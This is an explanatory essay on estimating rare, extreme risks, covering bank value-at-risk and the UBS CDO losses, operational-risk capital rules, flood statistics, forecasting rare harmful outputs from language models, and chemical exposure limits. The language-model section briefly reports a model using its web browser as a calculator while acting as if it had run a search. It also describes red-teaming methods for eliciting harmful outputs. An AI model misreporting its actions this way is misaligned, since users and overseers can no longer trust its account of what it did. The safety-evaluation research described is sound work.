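A model that responds slowly to changes in the market will eventually reflect them if the bank uses the right prices. Before 2007, several banks instead measured the risk of a fairly new kind of mortgage security using the price history of a different kind of bond.

To make a mortgage security, a bank pools thousands of home loans and sells claims on the repayments in layers called tranches. The lowest tranche takes the first losses, so the highest can earn AAA, the top credit rating, even when the loans are subprime (made to borrowers with poor credit). Banks then pooled tranches from many such securities and divided that pool into new tranches, creating a collateralised debt obligation (CDO). The safest layer, the "super senior", ranked above the CDO's other AAA tranches.

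The Swiss bank UBS held about $50 billion of super seniors just before the crisis. According to Jorion, it mapped AAA tranches of this type to the yields of ordinary AAA corporate bonds. The Swiss Federal Banking Commission's *Subprime Crisis* (2008) found that UBS regarded the holdings as "VaR neutral", so they did not appear in key internal risk reports. For many of them, UBS had bought protection against only the first 2% to 4% of losses. Statistical analysis of past prices had indicated that this would be enough, according to a passage from the bank's own report reproduced in Salmon's *How UBS Lost Money on Super-Senior Bonds*. The trading desk considered these positions fully hedged, but by the end of 2007 they accounted for about 63% of the losses on super seniors.

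In 2007 UBS lost $19 billion on mortgage securities. By the middle of 2008 its write-downs had reached $42.8 billion, including $21.7 billion on super senior tranches. Its daily losses exceeded its value-at-risk estimate 29 times in 2007, when two or three times would have been normal. All 29 came in the second half of the year, after none in 2006 or the first half of 2007, so its backtests had given no warning.

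The rating that justified the mapping was itself based largely on the record of a different asset, corporate debt. For *The Credit Crisis as a Problem in the Sociology of Knowledge*, MacKenzie (2011) interviewed people who had built, traded and rated these securities. At each rating agency, one group rated the mortgage securities and another rated CDOs. The CDO group had developed its models for pools of corporate debt, and largely treated each mortgage security like a corporate bond. It also needed to estimate correlation, the tendency of the securities to default together, but mortgage securities had defaulted too rarely to provide a reliable estimate. Standard & Poor's used 0.3, the same figure it used for companies in the same industry, and Moody's used a similar one.

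A simple model of the kind the agencies used shows how much depended on that number. Suppose a very large pool contains securities that each have a 5% chance of defaulting and pay nothing if they do. With correlation ρ, the share of the pool that defaults in a one-in-a-thousand disaster is:

Φ[(Φ⁻¹(0.05) + √ρ × Φ⁻¹(0.999)) / √(1 − ρ)]

Φ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below a given value, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse.

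| Correlation | Share defaulting in the disaster | Share of the pool that stays safe |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 52% | 48% |
| 0.5 | 78% | 22% |
| 0.8 | 99% | under 1% |

At a correlation of 0.3, a bank could sell almost half of this pool as extremely safe, compared with almost none of it at 0.8. One of MacKenzie's interviewees said that a correlation of 0.5 would have made it unprofitable to create CDOs from the middle tranches of mortgage securities. Around 2006, a few specialists at one agency modelled the underlying mortgages directly, as an exercise, and got a correlation of about 0.8. They were not responsible for rating these CDOs and never wrote up the result.

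The true figure was high because the mortgage securities were already diversified. Each contained loans from many parts of the country, so a slump in one city could do little damage. The main remaining danger was a nationwide fall in house prices, which would hit all the securities together, and pooling them again did little to reduce it. The agencies had in effect counted the benefit of diversification twice. When they rated CDOs made from tranches of corporate CDOs, however, a single group did the whole rating and analysed the underlying debts directly. Those products looked less profitable and remained a much smaller market.

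Closer attention to the historical record might have made the error worse. One estimate, based on US mortgage pools from 1995 to 2002, put the correlation between their losses at only 0.06, which made 0.3 look cautious. But US house prices rose throughout those years, and their last large nationwide fall had been in the Great Depression.

Many investors understood AAA to mean practically no risk of default. MacKenzie measures CDO failures by "events of default", which typically occurred when the value of a CDO's pool fell below the face value of the tranches originally rated AAA. These events occurred in around 30% of mortgage-based CDOs issued in 2005, over 40% of those from the first half of 2006, and over 70% of those from the second half. These CDOs pooled tranches of existing mortgage securities, and this second round of pooling, for which the rating agencies had the least evidence,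 produced the worst failures. The AAA tranches of the original mortgage securities did far better, and only a few had defaulted by 2011.

### Was the method to blame?

Jorion defended position-based risk models after the crisis. He argued that VaR was never meant to measure the worst possible loss, and that a bank can lose heavily with a perfect model if it chooses to take large risks and is unlucky. He accepted that UBS's model was flawed, but blamed the mapping to corporate bonds. Other banks did better. In 2007 Credit Suisse had nine exceedances and JPMorgan Chase eight, again with two or three expected. Goldman Sachs, which used a 95% VaR, had ten, with 13 expected. In December 2006 Goldman noticed that losses on its mortgage desk had exceeded VaR several days in a row, so it investigated and cut its exposure.

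The Goldman example is good evidence that exceedances can work as an alarm if prices are moving and managers investigate the cause. UBS had no such alarm for its super seniors because, as Jorion notes, their prices showed no volatility while the housing market was rising. Credit Suisse and JPMorgan Chase were successful only in relative terms, since each had about three times as many exceedances as expected.

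Jorion wanted banks to give recent data more weight and to make more use of stress tests, in which they estimate their losses in an imagined crisis. Position-based models make such tests possible, because a bank can apply any set of price changes to its current holdings, including changes that have never occurred. UBS did run stress tests, but the Swiss Federal Banking Commission found that the bank had based them on historical statistics and discarded harsher assumptions as unrealistic. The actual shocks were far larger than any the bank had tested.

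Experts disagree about whether banks could have done better with the data they had. Jorion cites work by Gunter Löffler, who found that standard models of US house prices would have produced a range of forecasts that included the actual fall. The Bank of England's Andrew Haldane argued that large banks had little reason to run serious stress tests because they expected the government to rescue them. That explanation fits UBS poorly, because its staff seem to have believed its risk estimates. The Swiss investigators found no sign that its managers or risk controllers had knowingly ignored the danger, and the bank was still adding super seniors in the second quarter of 2007.

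Supervisors from five countries compared 11 large firms in the Senior Supervisors Group's *Observations on Risk Management Practices during the Recent Market Turbulence* (2008). The firms that avoided the worst problems used several measures of risk, could change their models' assumptions quickly, and exercised their own judgment in valuing complex securities. The supervisors compared the firms after the fact, so some of the successful ones may also have been lucky.

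### Expected shortfall and prices that are too rare to model

VaR does not measure how large the losses are on the worst days. In the invented example, the bank's VaR would be $1.72 million whether its worst day cost $2.8 million or $28 million. Expected shortfall does reflect the size of these losses, because it is the average loss on the days beyond the threshold. For the five worst losses in the table, it is $2.14 million. After the 20% crash, the average of the new five worst losses is $4.20 million, nearly double, while VaR rises by only 8%.

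The Basel Committee's revised standard bases capital on expected shortfall, the average loss over the worst 2.5% of outcomes, calibrated to a period of market stress. Backtests still use VaR because it is simple to count how often losses exceed it. Expected shortfall depends on the few most extreme observations, so it needs more data than VaR for the same accuracy. O'Brien and Szerszen's estimates of expected shortfall were reasonably close before the crisis but too low and imprecise during it. Formulas for the shape of the tail can help when data are scarce, but they add assumptions.

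The Basel Committee also wrote a rule for risk factors with too little price history. To include a risk factor in its expected-shortfall model, a bank must find at least 100 real prices for it in the past year, or at least 24 with four or more in every 90-day period. If it can't, the factor is "non-modellable", and the bank must instead hold capital against a stress scenario for it.

This rule makes a lack of data costly for the bank. Under the old approach, a security that seldom traded could look safe because its price seldom moved. But the rule only requires enough prices, and does not require them to come from a period that included the relevant danger. A bank could also avoid the rule by mapping a rarely traded security to a frequently traded one, as UBS did, unless its supervisor objected. For mortgage securities and other securitisations, the Basel Committee went further and barred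 banks from using their own market-risk models.

Governments have been slow to put these rules into force. In June 2025 the European Commission postponed the EU's version to January 2027. The following month, the UK's Prudential Regulation Authority proposed to delay the part that covers banks' own models, including the treatment of non-modellable factors, until January 2028.

In March 2026, US regulators withdrew their 2023 plan and proposed a new one, which would replace VaR with expected shortfall, according to the law firm Orrick (2026). *Federal Banking Agencies' Basel III Endgame Mulligan* (2026), by the law firm Debevoise, notes that the proposal had no effective date. It would keep the category of non-modellable risk factors but soften the charge for some of them, known as type A. Banks could combine the type A charges as if the factors had zero correlation. The total would then be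 the square root of the sum of the squares, so 100 charges of $1 million each would come to $10 million instead of $100 million. The size of this discount depends on an assumption about how factors with few observed prices would move together in a crisis.

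## Extrapolating to losses larger than any on record

Historical simulation cannot include a price change worse than the worst one in its record. That limit is acceptable when a bank estimates a 99% daily value at risk, but other estimates concern much rarer events. Regulators have asked banks with a few years of records to estimate the annual loss expected to be exceeded only once in a thousand years, and engineers need to estimate the hundred-year flood for rivers with only decades of measurements. Banks and engineers both fit a curve to the largest events on record and extend it past the last one. The curve comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Analysts have also applied the theory to the size of pandemics and, more recently, to rare failures of language models.

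### How often and how large

A frequency-severity model is a common way to estimate a year's losses from events such as fraud or accidents. The analyst fits one probability distribution to the number of losses in a year, N, and another to the size of each loss, X. The annual loss is the sum:

Z = X₁ + X₂ + … + X_N

A computer then simulates, say, a million years. For each year it draws a number of losses, draws a size for each, and adds them up. The 99.9% annual loss is the total that only 1,000 of the million simulated years exceed. Estimating frequency and size separately lets a bank count its own losses for the frequency and use other banks' records for the sizes. Modellers typically assume that frequency and size are independent, according to *Should the advanced measurement approach be replaced with the standardized measurement approach* (Peters, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2016).

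If the losses have a heavy tail, the worst simulated years are mostly years with one enormous loss, not years with many ordinary ones. This gives a useful shortcut, which Mignola, Ugoccioni and Cope (2016), in *Comments on the BCBS proposal for a New Standardized Approach*, call the single-loss approximation:

99.9% annual loss ≈ F⁻¹(1 − 0.001/λ) + λμ

Here λ is the average number of losses a year and μ is their average size. The first term is the loss size that only a fraction 0.001/λ of losses exceed. For a bank with 100 losses a year, that is one loss in 100,000, or one every thousand years on average.

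### The shape of the tail

To estimate such a loss from a few hundred or a few thousand records, the analyst picks a high threshold, u, and looks only at the amounts by which losses exceed it. Under broad conditions, and almost regardless of how the ordinary losses are distributed, these excesses approach a generalised Pareto distribution as the threshold rises. The probability that an excess is larger than y is then:

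(1 + ξy/β)^(−1/ξ)

The parameter β sets the scale and ξ the shape. If ξ is negative, losses have an upper limit. If ξ is zero, the tail falls off exponentially, and if ξ is positive, the tail is heavy. If ξ is 1 or more, the average loss is infinite, so the average of the recorded losses does not converge as the record grows.

If a share p of all losses exceeds the threshold, the loss at quantile q is:

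u + (β/ξ)[((1 − q)/p)^(−ξ) − 1]

Suppose u and β are both €1 million and 5% of losses exceed the threshold. One in 50 of these large losses exceeds the 99.9% loss, since (1 − q)/p = 0.001/0.05 = 0.02. In millions of euros, the formula gives a 99.9% loss of 1 + 2 × (7.07 − 1), or about 13, when ξ = 0.5, and 1 + (50 − 1), or 50, when ξ = 1.

| Shape ξ | Size that 1 loss in 1,000 exceeds | Size that 1 loss in 100,000 exceeds |
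|---|---|---|
| 0 | €4.9 million | €9.5 million |
| 0.5 | €13 million | €140 million |
| 1 | €50 million | €5 billion |

The further the analyst extrapolates, the more the estimate depends on ξ, yet the data provide little information about ξ. Out of 100 losses above the threshold, about 44 should be larger than €2 million if ξ is 0.5, and 50 if ξ is 1. Only the few largest losses clearly distinguish the two values.

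The standard error of an estimate of ξ is roughly (1 + ξ)/√n, where n is the number of losses above the threshold. If a bank has recorded 400 losses and sets the threshold so that 5% of them exceed it, n is 20. An estimate of 0.5 for ξ then has a 95% confidence interval of about −0.2 to 1.2. That range includes negative values, which imply a maximum possible loss, and values above 1, which imply an infinite average loss.

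Even 100 large values may not be enough. Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, scored the toxicity of a language model's responses to 2,000 prompts and estimated ξ from the top 5%, which gave 0.69 with an interval from 0.24 to 1.00. In the example above, that interval would put the 99.9% loss anywhere from €7 million to €50 million. The fit passed a standard goodness-of-fit test. With 30,000 prompts, the interval narrowed and the estimate rose to 0.91. But toxicity scores cannot exceed 1, and Zhou found that this ceiling had distorted the fits. On a scale without the ceiling, and with a higher threshold, ξ was about zero.

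### The 99.9% standard for banks

In 1995 a rogue trader's hidden bets brought down Barings, a British bank. Banks usually modelled market risk and credit risk, and the loss fitted neither category. Basel II, the international capital rules of 2004, required banks to hold capital against this third category, operational risk, which includes fraud, error, system failure and lawsuits.

A bank could set its capital with a crude formula, such as 15% of its average gross income, or seek approval to use its own model under the Advanced Measurement Approach. It would then hold capital equal to the model's estimate of the 99.9th percentile of annual losses. Most of these were frequency-severity models. The rules sorted losses by Basel's seven types of event and eight lines of business, so a bank could have as many as 56 categories to model. US regulators went further than Basel by requiring large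 banks to use models (Ames, Schuermann and Scott, 2015, *Bank Capital for Operational Risk*).

*Loss Distribution Approach for Operational Risk Capital Modelling under Basel II* (2013) sets out how much data the standard would need if a bank relied on observed losses alone. With 1,000 losses from a typical heavy-tailed distribution, the uncertainty in the 99.9th percentile of single losses is larger than the estimate. To estimate the 99.9th percentile of annual losses to within 10%, a bank would need about a million losses, or 100,000 years of annual totals. The largest pool of shared data, run by the industry group ORX, held some 350,000 losses from 65 firms in early 2015. Those losses came from many businesses, and ORX had removed details that might have helped a bank identify the relevant ones.

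*Robust Estimation of Operational Risk* (2010) points out that only five of 5,000 observations lie beyond the 99.9% point, so five freak losses are enough to make a direct estimate meaningless. In *Challenges and pitfalls in measuring operational risk from loss data*, Cope, Mignola and colleagues examined whether banks could meet the 99.9% standard with the internal or external data they had. They found many of the problems "insurmountable" and proposed changing the rules.

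Banks had little data on very large losses, so they also relied on judgment. The rules required them to combine their own loss data with other banks' losses, imagined scenarios, and an assessment of their controls. BIS's *Results from the 2008 Loss Data Collection Exercise for Operational Risk* reports that at many banks, imagined losses above €10 million outnumbered actual ones by about twenty to one.

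The resulting capital figures were unstable. Ames and colleagues describe how one large loss might barely change a bank's capital figure if staff put it in one category, but raise it enormously if they put it in another. The right category was often debatable. For example, staff could class traders' rigging of LIBOR, a benchmark interest rate, as internal fraud or as a bad business practice. Fines after the financial crisis made the problem worse. US regulators' penalties on financial institutions rose from $31.3 billion in 2012 to $61.7 billion in 2014. A bank that paid a record fine usually tightened its controls, but the fine stayed in its data and still pushed up its capital estimate.

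Ames and colleagues suggested that regulators set the shape parameter for all banks and leave each bank to estimate only the scale. They also suggested estimating a less extreme quantile, such as 95%, and multiplying it by a number set by regulators. Either change would have made capital requirements steadier, but neither would have shown the true shape of the tail, since regulators would have had to choose the shape parameter or the multiplier largely by judgment.

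A backtest could not have settled whether the banks' estimates were right either. Sixty-five banks observed for ten years provide 650 bank-years, in which correct 99.9% estimates should produce fewer than one loss above the estimate. Supervisors can detect a bad estimate of 99% daily value at risk within a year or two, but detecting a bad estimate of one bank's 99.9% annual loss would take centuries.

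### A formula instead of a model

In March 2016 the Basel Committee proposed to withdraw the models. The Basel Committee's *Standardised Measurement Approach for operational risk* (2016) blames their complexity and the wide range of modelling practices, which had made banks hard to compare and "eroded confidence" in their capital ratios. For all but the smallest banks, the replacement was a single formula, here in millions of euros:

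capital = 110 + (B − 110) × ln(e − 1 + L/B)

B depends on the size of the business. L is the sum of seven times the bank's average annual losses over ten years, seven times the part of that average from losses above €10 million, and five times the part from losses above €100 million. A bank for which B and L are both €1 billion must hold €1 billion. If it had twice as many losses of every size, L would double and the requirement would rise to about €1.28 billion.

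Cope, who had helped show that the old standard could not be met, was among those who objected to the new one. Mignola and colleagues compared two banks with the same size and average losses, one with only small losses and the other with only very large ones. The formula would require the second bank to hold at most 50% more capital than the first, whereas a model would show a difference of more than thirtyfold. They also calculated that the capital required by the formula would cover anything from the 99th to the 99.9999th percentile of annual losses, depending on the bank.

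Peters and colleagues simulated 1,000 years of losses for banks whose size and underlying risk never changed, and found that required capital could still more than double from one year to the next. This is compatible with the earlier complaint, because the formula responds to whichever large losses fall within the last ten years but compresses lasting differences between banks. Peters and colleagues wanted regulators to keep the models and standardise how banks built them.

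The critics did not solve the problem of scarce data. In their simulations, Mignola and colleagues found that a simple internal model gave steadier results than the formula. But they fitted a lognormal distribution to losses drawn from one, so their model had the right type of tail, which real banks could not know. All three critics also worked for large banks, Intesa Sanpaolo and Credit Suisse, though their arithmetic is easy to check.

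The final standard of December 2017 dropped the extra weights for large losses. It also let national supervisors choose to ignore past losses, which weakened the case that the formula would make banks comparable. "Simplicity won the day," a Credit Suisse risk manager says in *Revised SMA could allow banks to ignore past op risk losses*. Banks still planned to use their internal models for Pillar 2, the part of the rules that lets supervisors ask a particular bank for extra capital, according to *Op risk modelling to survive move to SMA*. In the United States, where regulators had relied on the models most, the capital proposal of March 2026 would remove internal models for operational and credit risk, according to the Federal Reserve Board's *Regulatory Capital Rule* (2026).

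### The hundred-year flood

Hydrologists extrapolate in much the same way, with better data. A gauge measures a river's flow continuously, so nobody has to decide whether to report a flood or which category it belongs in. The analyst fits a distribution to the highest flow of each year. The 1% flood is the flow that the river has a 1% chance of reaching or exceeding in any year. In the 1960s the US government made it the basis for national flood insurance, according to the US Geological Survey's *We had a "100-year flood" two years in a row*.

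Its common name, the "100-year flood", misleads people into expecting a century between floods. Over a 30-year mortgage, a house at the edge of the 1% floodplain has this chance of flooding at least once:

1 − 0.99³⁰ = 26%

Floods also come irregularly. On the Embarras River in Illinois, the USGS found that between 4 and 28 years passed between "10-year" floods over 98 years of records. A record of that length contains about ten 10-year floods, enough to estimate their size fairly well. But a 100-year flood has only a 1% chance of happening each year, so there is a 37% probability that 98 years of records will include none.

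For the Big Piney River in Missouri, the 90% confidence interval for the 1% flood runs from 36,600 to 56,400 cubic feet per second. The upper figure is 54% above the lower one, but the corresponding river levels are 20.6 and 22.85 feet, only 11% apart. Water spreads out as it rises, so even a large error in the estimated flow may change the required height of a flood wall by only a couple of feet. For a bank, however, an error in the estimated size of a loss produces an equal error in the capital needed to cover it.

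The 26% figure is correct only if the annual chance stays at 1%. The USGS acknowledges that the size of a 100-year flood may change over time, because towns pave over land, engineers build dams and the climate changes. If the annual chance has risen to 2%, the 30-year chance is 45%.

Hydrologists disagree about what to do about this. Some argue that climate change has made the old estimates unsafe, and want to fit distributions whose parameters change over time. Others reply that rivers have always had runs of wet and dry decades, so a trend in 50 years of data may be one of those runs. Fitting a trend also means estimating at least one more parameter from the same few large floods, which already give a wide interval for the 1% flood. Adding older years, the usual remedy for a short record, helps only if the river behaved then as it does now. A sensible engineer might use the stationary estimate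 where the record shows no clear change and nobody has altered the land upstream, and add a margin for climate change. The flood record can't be used to set the size of that margin, so it has to come from climate models or judgment.

### Rare behaviour of language models

A developer may test a language model on thousands of queries and then release it to users who send billions. If a failure is common enough to show up in tests, it is simple to forecast how often it will occur after release. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) multiplies the average failure rate by the expected number of queries, so a rate of one in 10,000 would mean 100 failures in a million queries. Even this forecast depends on what counts as a failure. One model it tested produced gibberish in 6% of responses, while another hardly ever produced gibberish but failed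 to refuse in 14%.

When the tests contain no failures, multiplication gives zero. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, instead measured how close each query came to causing one. A model's responses vary from one attempt to the next, so every query has some probability p of producing a given harmful output, even if the model refuses nearly every time. The researchers, most of them at the AI company Anthropic, converted p into a score:

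ψ = −log(−log p)

They then took the ten highest scores in the test set and fitted a straight line to the logarithm of S, the share of queries that score above ψ:

log S(ψ) = aψ + b

Extending the line predicts the score of the riskiest query in a much larger set. A straight line here corresponds to ξ = 0 in the generalised Pareto distribution. The method therefore assumes that ξ is 0 on a suitably stretched scale instead of estimating it.

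Suppose the riskiest query in 100 has a one-in-a-million chance of producing the output, and the riskiest in 1,000 has a one-in-10,000 chance. In powers of ten, the exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If this trend continues, it shrinks by another third with each tenfold increase in queries, to 2.67 at 10,000 queries and 1.78 at 100,000. The riskiest of 100,000 queries should then produce the output about once in 60 attempts, though no query in the test had a chance nearly that high.

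Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They made forecasts from small samples and checked them against sets of up to 90,000 queries. When they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true highest probability, and 72% were across all settings. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or about fiftyfold, so the forecasts outside the factor of ten must have missed by more than a thousandfold on average. Most of these large errors involved tiny probabilities. The method underestimated the highest probability only 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

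For most of these tests, Jones and colleagues measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence because that takes little computation, but a model can convey the same information in many other words. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) estimated the probability of any harmful response. They altered a model's internal activity to make the model less safe, sampled its responses, and weighted each one by how likely the original model was to produce it relative to the altered model. A harmful response that is 1,000 times as likely from the altered model as from the original counts as a thousandth of a response. The estimates matched those from direct sampling but needed only a tenth to a twentieth as many samples.

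Angell and colleagues also found that a forecast can depend heavily on the wording of the test queries. For one question about demeaning people because of their gender, they estimated that Microsoft's Phi-4 had a five in a trillion chance of giving a harmful answer. For the riskiest of 25 ordinary rewordings, the estimate was 1.5 in 1,000. When they used part of their queries to predict the worst case in the rest, the predictions were accurate, but the test was easy because they had split 7,725 rewordings of 309 questions at random. The two parts were therefore very similar, and the second was only about twice the size of the first.

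Jones and colleagues also assumed that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution. They designed their experiments so that this was true, and did not study what happens when it is false. Real users may change their questions as they learn what a model can do, and people trying to misuse it will adapt on purpose.

The forecast can fail even without such a change, if a dangerous kind of query is too rare to appear in the test. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) gives the example of a prompt that occurs once in 100 million. A test of a million prompts will probably contain none, so the line will describe only the other prompts, but a deployment of ten billion will contain about 100. Schwarzer and Niekum tried the method on real user prompts marked as toxic, and measured the chance that a response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast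 of the worst case was too low for all eleven models they tested.

Schwarzer and Niekum argue that no forecaster can predict the rare scores if the common ones carry little information about them, and they propose training the model so that its highest scores fall on a line. In two artificial settings, this cut the forecast's squared error by factors of about 60 and 14. But the training sets included the rare kinds of input, and the tests used only new examples of the same kinds. The method can make a known rare danger easier to forecast, but it has not been shown to help with an unknown one.

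Developers can reduce the mismatch between tests and use by testing on real conversations. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took ChatGPT users' conversations with an earlier model and had the new model write the next reply. They counted how often 20 kinds of misbehaviour occurred, without extrapolating a tail. Their forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the rates after release. For GPT-5.4, the forecasts were no more accurate overall than assuming that the previous model's rates would continue, though they were more accurate for 8 of the 11 kinds whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5.

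In the worst miss, the researchers predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 of a behaviour in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times the prediction. Most of that error came from differences between the simulation and the live product. Replacing the new model's own conversations with older ones changed the estimates by a factor of 2.5 at most. This is good evidence that past queries resemble future ones from one release to the next, at least for fairly common misbehaviour in ordinary chat. Williams and colleagues warn against assuming the same after a sudden change in a model's abilities. A catastrophic failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. If the failure depends on an ability that earlier models lacked, old conversations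 may never trigger it, however many the developer replays.

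## Setting limits for chemicals from dose and exposure

Chemical regulators usually extrapolate from doses large enough to make laboratory animals ill to the far smaller doses in people's water, food and air, whereas banks extrapolate from ordinary losses to enormous ones. Regulators can seldom determine the effects of these smaller doses directly from records of human illness, because chemicals, like drugs, can cause illnesses that appear only decades later. Nobody wants to wait until people are harmed to learn that a new substance is dangerous, either.

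US regulators have long followed a method that a committee of the National Research Council set out in 1983. The National Academies' *The Nature of Risk Assessment*, a chapter of the committee's report, defines four steps. Hazard identification establishes whether a chemical can cause a particular harm, such as cancer or a birth defect. Dose-response assessment estimates how much harm each dose causes. Exposure assessment estimates how much of the chemical people take in, how often and for how long. Risk characterisation combines these estimates into an expected amount of harm and describes the uncertainty. The committee kept these steps separate from risk management, where regulators decide what to do and also consider costs and politics.

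### A safe dose for harms other than cancer

The solvent 1,4-dioxane is a good example because several governments have assessed it. Factories use it in coatings, adhesives and chemical manufacture, and people take it in mainly through water, according to EPA's *Toxicological Review of 1,4-Dioxane (CAS No. 123-91-1)*. The findings for hazard identification are that high doses damage the liver and kidneys, and that the solvent causes tumours in rats and mice.

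For liver damage, regulators assume that there is a threshold, a dose below which the body copes. Their main evidence is a rat experiment from 1974. Male rats that received 9.6 mg of dioxane per kilogram of body weight a day showed no liver damage, while those that received 94 mg did. ATSDR's *Regulations and Advisories*, from a US federal health agency, takes the lower figure, roughly 10, and divides it by two uncertainty factors:

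10 / (10 × 10) = 0.1 mg per kg a day

The first factor of 10 allows for people being more sensitive than rats, and the second for some people being more sensitive than others. EPA calls such a limit a reference dose, a daily dose that is unlikely to harm people even over a lifetime. EPA's *1,4-Dioxane (CASRN 123-91-1)* started from the same rats but used a total factor of 300, which gave 0.03. Regulators add factors when the evidence has other gaps. For instance, if every tested dose caused harm, they start from the lowest one and divide by a further factor, as *Utilizing uncertainty factors in MRL derivation* explains. EPA typically sets each factor at 3 or 10, for a total between 10 and 3,000, according to FEMA, the US emergency management agency.

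The starting point is imprecise because it has to be one of the doses the experimenters chose to test. In the dioxane study, the damage might begin just above 9.6 mg or only near 94 mg. The starting point also depends on the number of animals. If none of 50 rats falls ill, the true risk at that dose could still be as high as 6%. A small experiment is therefore more likely to miss a harm, and so to justify a higher limit.

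The benchmark dose avoids both problems. The analyst fits a curve to the results at all the doses and finds the dose at which the curve predicts a chosen amount of harm, often 10% more animals affected than in the untreated group. If that dose is 8 mg/kg a day and its lower 95% confidence limit is 5, the regulator starts from 5. A small or erratic experiment gives a wider confidence interval and so a stricter exposure limit, which gives the manufacturer a reason to run a better experiment.

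### A cancer risk at every dose

For cancer, regulators often assume that there is no threshold and that risk is proportional to dose. Under this linear no-threshold assumption, they draw a straight line from the benchmark dose down to zero. If a dose of 5 mg/kg a day gives 10% of animals tumours, the slope of the line is 0.1/5, or 0.02 per mg/kg a day. For people who take in 0.0005 mg/kg a day:

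lifetime cancer risk = 0.02 × 0.0005 = 0.00001, or 1 in 100,000

The line spans a ten-thousandfold range of doses with no observations. If risk rose with the square of the dose, the estimated risk would be one in a billion, and if there were a threshold above 0.0005, the estimate would be zero. These curves are hard to distinguish with animal tests. The usual test in 1983 gave one group of animals the highest dose they could tolerate and another group half of it. If each group had 50 animals and five developed tumours at the full dose, the straight line would predict 2.5 cases at half the dose and the squared curve would predict 1.25.

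The committee showed five curves that fitted one experiment on mice about equally well but diverged widely at low doses. Larger experiments help only a little. The largest on record, with 24,000 animals, aimed to find the dose that raised the incidence of tumours by 1%. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one tumour at a true risk of 1 in 100,000, experimenters would need about 300,000 animals.

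The choice of curve therefore depends on biology. Supporters of the straight line point out that some chemicals damage DNA, and that a single damaged cell may be enough to start a cancer. People also vary, so a population may have no common threshold even if each person has one. In the 24,000-animal study, bladder cancers seemed to have a threshold, but replotting the data at a finer scale showed that tumours increased with dose even at the lowest doses. Opponents reply that very high doses can overwhelm the body's ability to break a chemical down, and so cause cancers that would never occur at ordinary doses. They also argue that chemicals which cause cancer without damaging DNA are more likely to have thresholds, though the committee regarded this argument as still open to challenge.

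Regulators who agree about the uncertainty can still set very different limits. Nobody fully understands how dioxane causes tumours. The State of New Jersey followed EPA's guidelines, which call for a straight line in such cases, and used a slope of 0.1 from liver tumours in female mice. For an adult who weighs 80 kg and drinks 2.4 litres of water a day, a risk of one in a million corresponds to this concentration:

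(0.000001 × 80) / (0.1 × 2.4) = 0.00033 mg per litre, or 0.33 micrograms

In its *Screening Assessment for the Challenge*, the Government of Canada judged that dioxane probably doesn't damage genes, so it assumed there is a threshold dose below which the chemical causes no harm. Health Canada's *1,4-dioxane in Drinking Water* proposed a limit of 50 micrograms per litre to prevent liver effects that precede cancer in rats, and Canada has since adopted that limit.

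| Basis for the limit | Dioxane in water, micrograms per litre |
|---|---|
| EPA's reference dose, if all exposure came from water | 1,000 |
| Canada's limit, assuming a threshold for cancer | 50 |
| One-in-a-million cancer risk, assuming a straight line | 0.33 |

Drinking water with dioxane at the Canadian limit for a lifetime carries a cancer risk of about 1 in 6,700 under New Jersey's assumptions and practically none under Canada's. The estimated risk also depends on the choice of experiment. An earlier EPA slope for dioxane, which measures the added cancer risk per unit of dose, was 0.011, and the later one was about nine times higher.

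### Exposure, and an estimate that nobody can backtest

Exposure is easier to measure than the effect of a small dose, but exposure data are often missing too. *Regulatory Framework*, by the state regulators' coalition ITRC, reports that EPA required every US water system serving more than 10,000 people to test for dioxane from 2013 to 2015. For most chemicals, analysts must instead estimate exposure from emissions or from measurements on a few workers. Exposure also depends on how people use a product, since a solvent that is harmless outdoors may build up in a small, unventilated room. Mixtures are even harder to assess. For example, smoking and asbestos together cause far more cancer than analysts would predict from data on each alone.

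Suppose a city of a million people has one microgram of dioxane in each litre of its water. An adult there takes in 0.00003 mg/kg a day, a thousandth of EPA's reference dose. With a slope of 0.1, the cancer risk is three in a million, or three extra cases in the city over a lifetime. Roughly 400,000 residents will develop cancer anyway, and that total can vary by hundreds through chance alone, so no one could tell from a cancer registry whether the dioxane caused three cases, thirty or none.

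Because nobody can correct the estimate afterwards, regulators build in caution beforehand by multiplying safety factors, and the combined factor can be more cautious than each one alone. Suppose each factor of 10 in the reference dose is large enough for 95% of chemicals, and the differences the two factors allow for are independent and follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, centred on no difference. A combined factor of 26 would then be enough for 95% of chemicals, while the usual factor of 100 would be enough for 99%. Whether to require the extra protection is a policy choice, but the resulting reference dose is easily mistaken for a purely scientific finding.

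### The dispute at EPA

EPA cited this accumulation of caution as one reason for overhauling its chemical assessments in 2026. Since 1985 its Integrated Risk Information System (IRIS) had handled hazard identification and dose-response assessment for the whole agency, and other offices had used the resulting values to write rules. In an April memo, *Future Development and Use of Risk Assessments*, EPA's deputy administrator, Fotouhi (2026), transferred this work to the offices that write the rules and told them to review past decisions that had relied on IRIS values. ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, described the memo as the end of the programme and reported that it cast doubt on more than 500 assessments. EPA had already reassigned most of the programme's scientists.

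Fotouhi's main example was ethylene oxide, a gas that hospital suppliers use to sterilise equipment. Critics had complained that the IRIS value was at least 10,000 times lower than natural levels in the human body. That gap doesn't prove the value wrong. If the value corresponds to a one-in-a-million risk and risk rises in a straight line with dose, the body's own ethylene oxide gives about 1% of people cancer, which would be very hard to notice. The errors EPA has quantified are much smaller than 10,000-fold. By Fotouhi's account, the choice of curve and the use of an upper confidence limit made the value up to five times too strict.

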